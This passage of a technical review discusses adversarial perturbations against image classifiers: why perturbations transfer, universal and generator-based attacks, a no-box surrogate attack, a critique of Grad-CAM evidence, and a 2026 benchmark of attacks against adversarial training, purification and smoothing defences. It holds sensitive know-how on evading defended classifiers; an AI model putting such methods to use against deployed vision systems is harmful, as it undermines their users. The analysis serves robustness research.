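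Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, which is a harder test than predicting the labels of one dataset.

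Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations. Networks trained on these reached 23.2% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 74.5% for networks trained on perturbations made for single images. Accuracy was between 57% and 61% when the researchers computed each perturbation from two to eight images, but it dropped to 34.3% with 16 images and to 19.1% with 256.

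The more images a perturbation had to work on, the less a new network could usually learn from it. A generator can vary its output but uses the same weights for every image, so its perturbations could fall anywhere in this range. Repeating the experiment with GAP's targeted generator would show where they fall.

Park and colleagues' transfer results seem to conflict with those in Nakka and Salzmann's LTP paper. Park and colleagues' universal perturbations transferred less well than perturbations made for single images, both to another ResNet-18 and to VGG16. This supports the idea that predictive patterns drive transfer. But Nakka and Salzmann found that, with the same loss, a generator's perturbations transferred far better than PGD's.

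The different goals of the attacks may explain this. Park and colleagues' perturbations were targeted, so they had to contain patterns that would lead another network to predict the chosen label. LTP only has to disrupt the features that support the correct label, and a repeating texture might do that without resembling any class. If so, the success of an untargeted attack is weak evidence that a perturbation contains predictive patterns.

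### Perturbations that act as features

Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested what a perturbation does on its own. They ran an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two separately through VGG-19 and recorded the scores for all labels. They then calculated how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for the image and for the perturbation.

The method was first checked by adding pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, the photograph with the matching label was the one with the higher correlation.

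When a universal perturbation targeting "sea lion" was added to an image, the classifier's scores for the result correlated more strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone than with its scores for the image alone, where the correlation was close to zero. Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation contains features of its own and that the image acts like noise added to it. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the scores more than the image did, but by a smaller margin.

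Perturbations that PGD made for a single image behaved differently. The classifier's scores still followed the image more closely than the perturbation, although the label was wrong, and the classifier responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues suggest that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its image. This is consistent with the relabelling experiment, because the networks there always received the perturbation and the image together.

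If images are only background noise to a universal perturbation, an attacker should be able to train on unrelated pictures. Zhang, Benz and colleagues trained on a substitute dataset and report results comparable to those of attacks trained on the original data. The same idea would also help explain why generators trained on paintings can fool classifiers of photographs. But the choice of training images matters to some extent, since LTP transferred much less well when trained on X-rays than on paintings.

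The same analysis would be easy to run on a generator. If SSAE's perturbations produced similar scores with and without the photograph, they would be features in this sense. SSAE's loss only rewards turning the photograph's features away from their original direction, so it doesn't require the scores to be similar.

### A surrogate trained on twenty images

Networks can share weaknesses even when one of them was trained on very little data. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen assume an attacker who has no suitable pre-trained model and cannot query the target. For each image they attack, they train an auto-encoder on at most 20 images from two classes and use it as the surrogate rather than as the generator.

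An auto-encoder can copy its input without learning much about what distinguishes the classes. The most effective version therefore trains it to turn every image of a class into one chosen picture of that class. Li and colleagues then run 200 steps of iterative FGSM against this auto-encoder, followed by 100 steps that enlarge the change in the encoder's features.

With ten face images for each surrogate, the attack reduced a commercial celebrity recogniser's accuracy from 100% to 15.4%. Using Arcface, a large pre-trained face model, as the surrogate was about as effective. Shared sensitivity to basic image features is a more plausible explanation than similar boundaries between classes, because each auto-encoder had learned only a tiny task. The perturbation budget in the open-source face tests was large, at about 25 levels.

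### What SSAE's heat maps show

As evidence of how a classifier fails, Lu and colleagues show Grad-CAM heat maps for several Imagenette photographs before and after the attack. They report that the regions relevant to the label change completely.

Grad-CAM produces a map for one chosen class. It takes the filter maps from a late layer, weights each by how much it raises the score for that class, and adds them up. Lu and colleagues do not say which class they used. If they mapped the predicted class each time, they may have compared a map for "dog" with a map for "golf ball", which could differ even on one unchanged photograph.

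The heat map is likely to move somewhat even when the class stays the same. ResNet18 averages its last filter maps to get its feature vector, and SSAE trains its generator to change that vector's direction. An attack that does this will usually change a heat map built from the same filter maps. The pictures therefore illustrate the failure but don't establish its cause. The classifier may err because it relies on the wrong region, or the heat map may move because the features have already changed.

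A better test would hold the class fixed and measure the correlation between the maps before and after the attack. It would also include FGSM and random noise of the same size, and compare images that fool the classifier with those that don't. If the maps changed just as much when the attack failed, the change could not explain the errors.

### Adversarial training and purification

If attacks exploit non-robust features, a classifier that doesn't rely on them should be harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering training images to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack.

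The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which is slow because every training step needs new adversarial images. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, sped this up by using FGSM from a random starting point instead of PGD. Their ImageNet classifier trained in 12 hours and was 43% accurate under attack with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 85.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for an adversarially trained classifier, and 46.1% under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues' classifier, with ordinary training, reached 95.3% on clean images, though the networks differ. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, adversarial training gave 45.3% on clean images and 21.6% under attack.

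Ilyas and colleagues expect robust training to lower accuracy when non-robust features carry information that the robust ones lack. They also give an example where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only robust training produces it. Some kinds of data therefore allow robustness without a loss of accuracy.

Purification cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. HGD is a denoiser trained to restore the features that the classifier would compute from the clean image, and NRP is another purifying network. DiffPure adds random noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. Randomized smoothing, a related defence, uses the classifier to label many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label.

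### Generators against defended classifiers

Wang and colleagues include all of these defences in their 2026 benchmark. The table shows the share of images that each defended classifier mislabelled, with a budget of 16 levels:

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
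| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| ADA | 38.4% | 1.4% | 27.9% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 41.2% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 59.8% | 45.3% |
| DSVA | 42.5% | 72.7% | 33.2% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| CDA | 42.1% | 94.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 97.3% | 29.4% | 69.8% | 26.0% |

The adversarially trained model, from Wong and Rice's paper, mislabelled 41.1% of LTP's images. Most of these were probably ordinary errors, since the benchmark counts every wrong label, including labels the model would also have given the unchanged image. The benchmark doesn't report the error rate on clean images, but it is probably about 38%, because iterative FGSM, which transfers poorly, scores 39.7%, and no untargeted attack scores below ADA's 38.4%.

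The targeted tests fit this reading. An ordinary mistake rarely produces the one label that the attacker has chosen, and the three targeted generators succeeded on only 0.1% or 0.2% of the images against this model. (OPS scores 45.2% here as a targeted attack, but no other targeted attack exceeds 0.3%, so its figure may count any wrong label.)

If the ordinary error rate is 38%, LTP fooled the model on only about 5% of the images it would otherwise have labelled correctly, compared with 37% for OPS and 53% for DRA.

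DRA is a gradient attack that first fine-tunes the surrogate model so that the surrogate's gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class more closely. The attack may then change features that a robust classifier also uses. This fits the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, although other effects of the fine-tuning could be responsible.

Resisting LTP does not make the model secure. LTP trains against an ordinary classifier, and a robust classifier may not use the features that LTP disrupts. An attacker with the gradients of Wong and Rice's ImageNet model can reduce its accuracy to 43% by changing each pixel value by at most 2 levels. Transferred LTP images caused fewer errors, even with a limit eight times as large. To measure how vulnerable a robust model is to generators, researchers would have to train a generator against that model.

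The lowest score in each of the other columns gives a rough upper limit on that defence's error on unattacked images, assuming that attacks rarely correct more mistakes than they cause. The limits are about 1% for HGD, 9% for DiffPure, 15% for NRP and 26% for smoothing. HGD therefore barely reduces accuracy on unattacked images, but it is nearly useless against LTP. It may remove fine noise well but leave LTP's repeating textures in place.

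DiffPure reduces LTP's success rate to 26.0%, compared with 98% to 100% on the undefended convolutional networks. GE-AdvGAN and DSVA succeed more often than LTP against DiffPure, although both are weaker than LTP on most undefended networks. OPS still succeeds on 88.9% of the images after DiffPure, so its perturbations cannot just be noise that purification removes.

The adversarially trained model dates from 2020, and Wang and colleagues call for tests against stronger defences.

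### Large pre-trained encoders

Many newer systems build on large image encoders trained without a fixed list of labels. DSVA trains its generator against two of these, DINO and MAE, but its images still fooled the benchmark's undefended convolutional networks most of the time and its transformers about half the time. Classifiers trained with labels and encoders trained without them therefore appear to depend on some of the same fragile features, so labels cannot be the only source of the weakness.

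Vision-language models learn to match images with text, often by placing an image and its caption close together in a shared feature space. According to Wang and colleagues, this shared space helps attacks transfer between such models. One attack they describe, VLATTACK, searches for changes to the image and text together and transfers to unseen models. A one-pass image generator can't change the text, so these results don't show how well the generator would work on its own.
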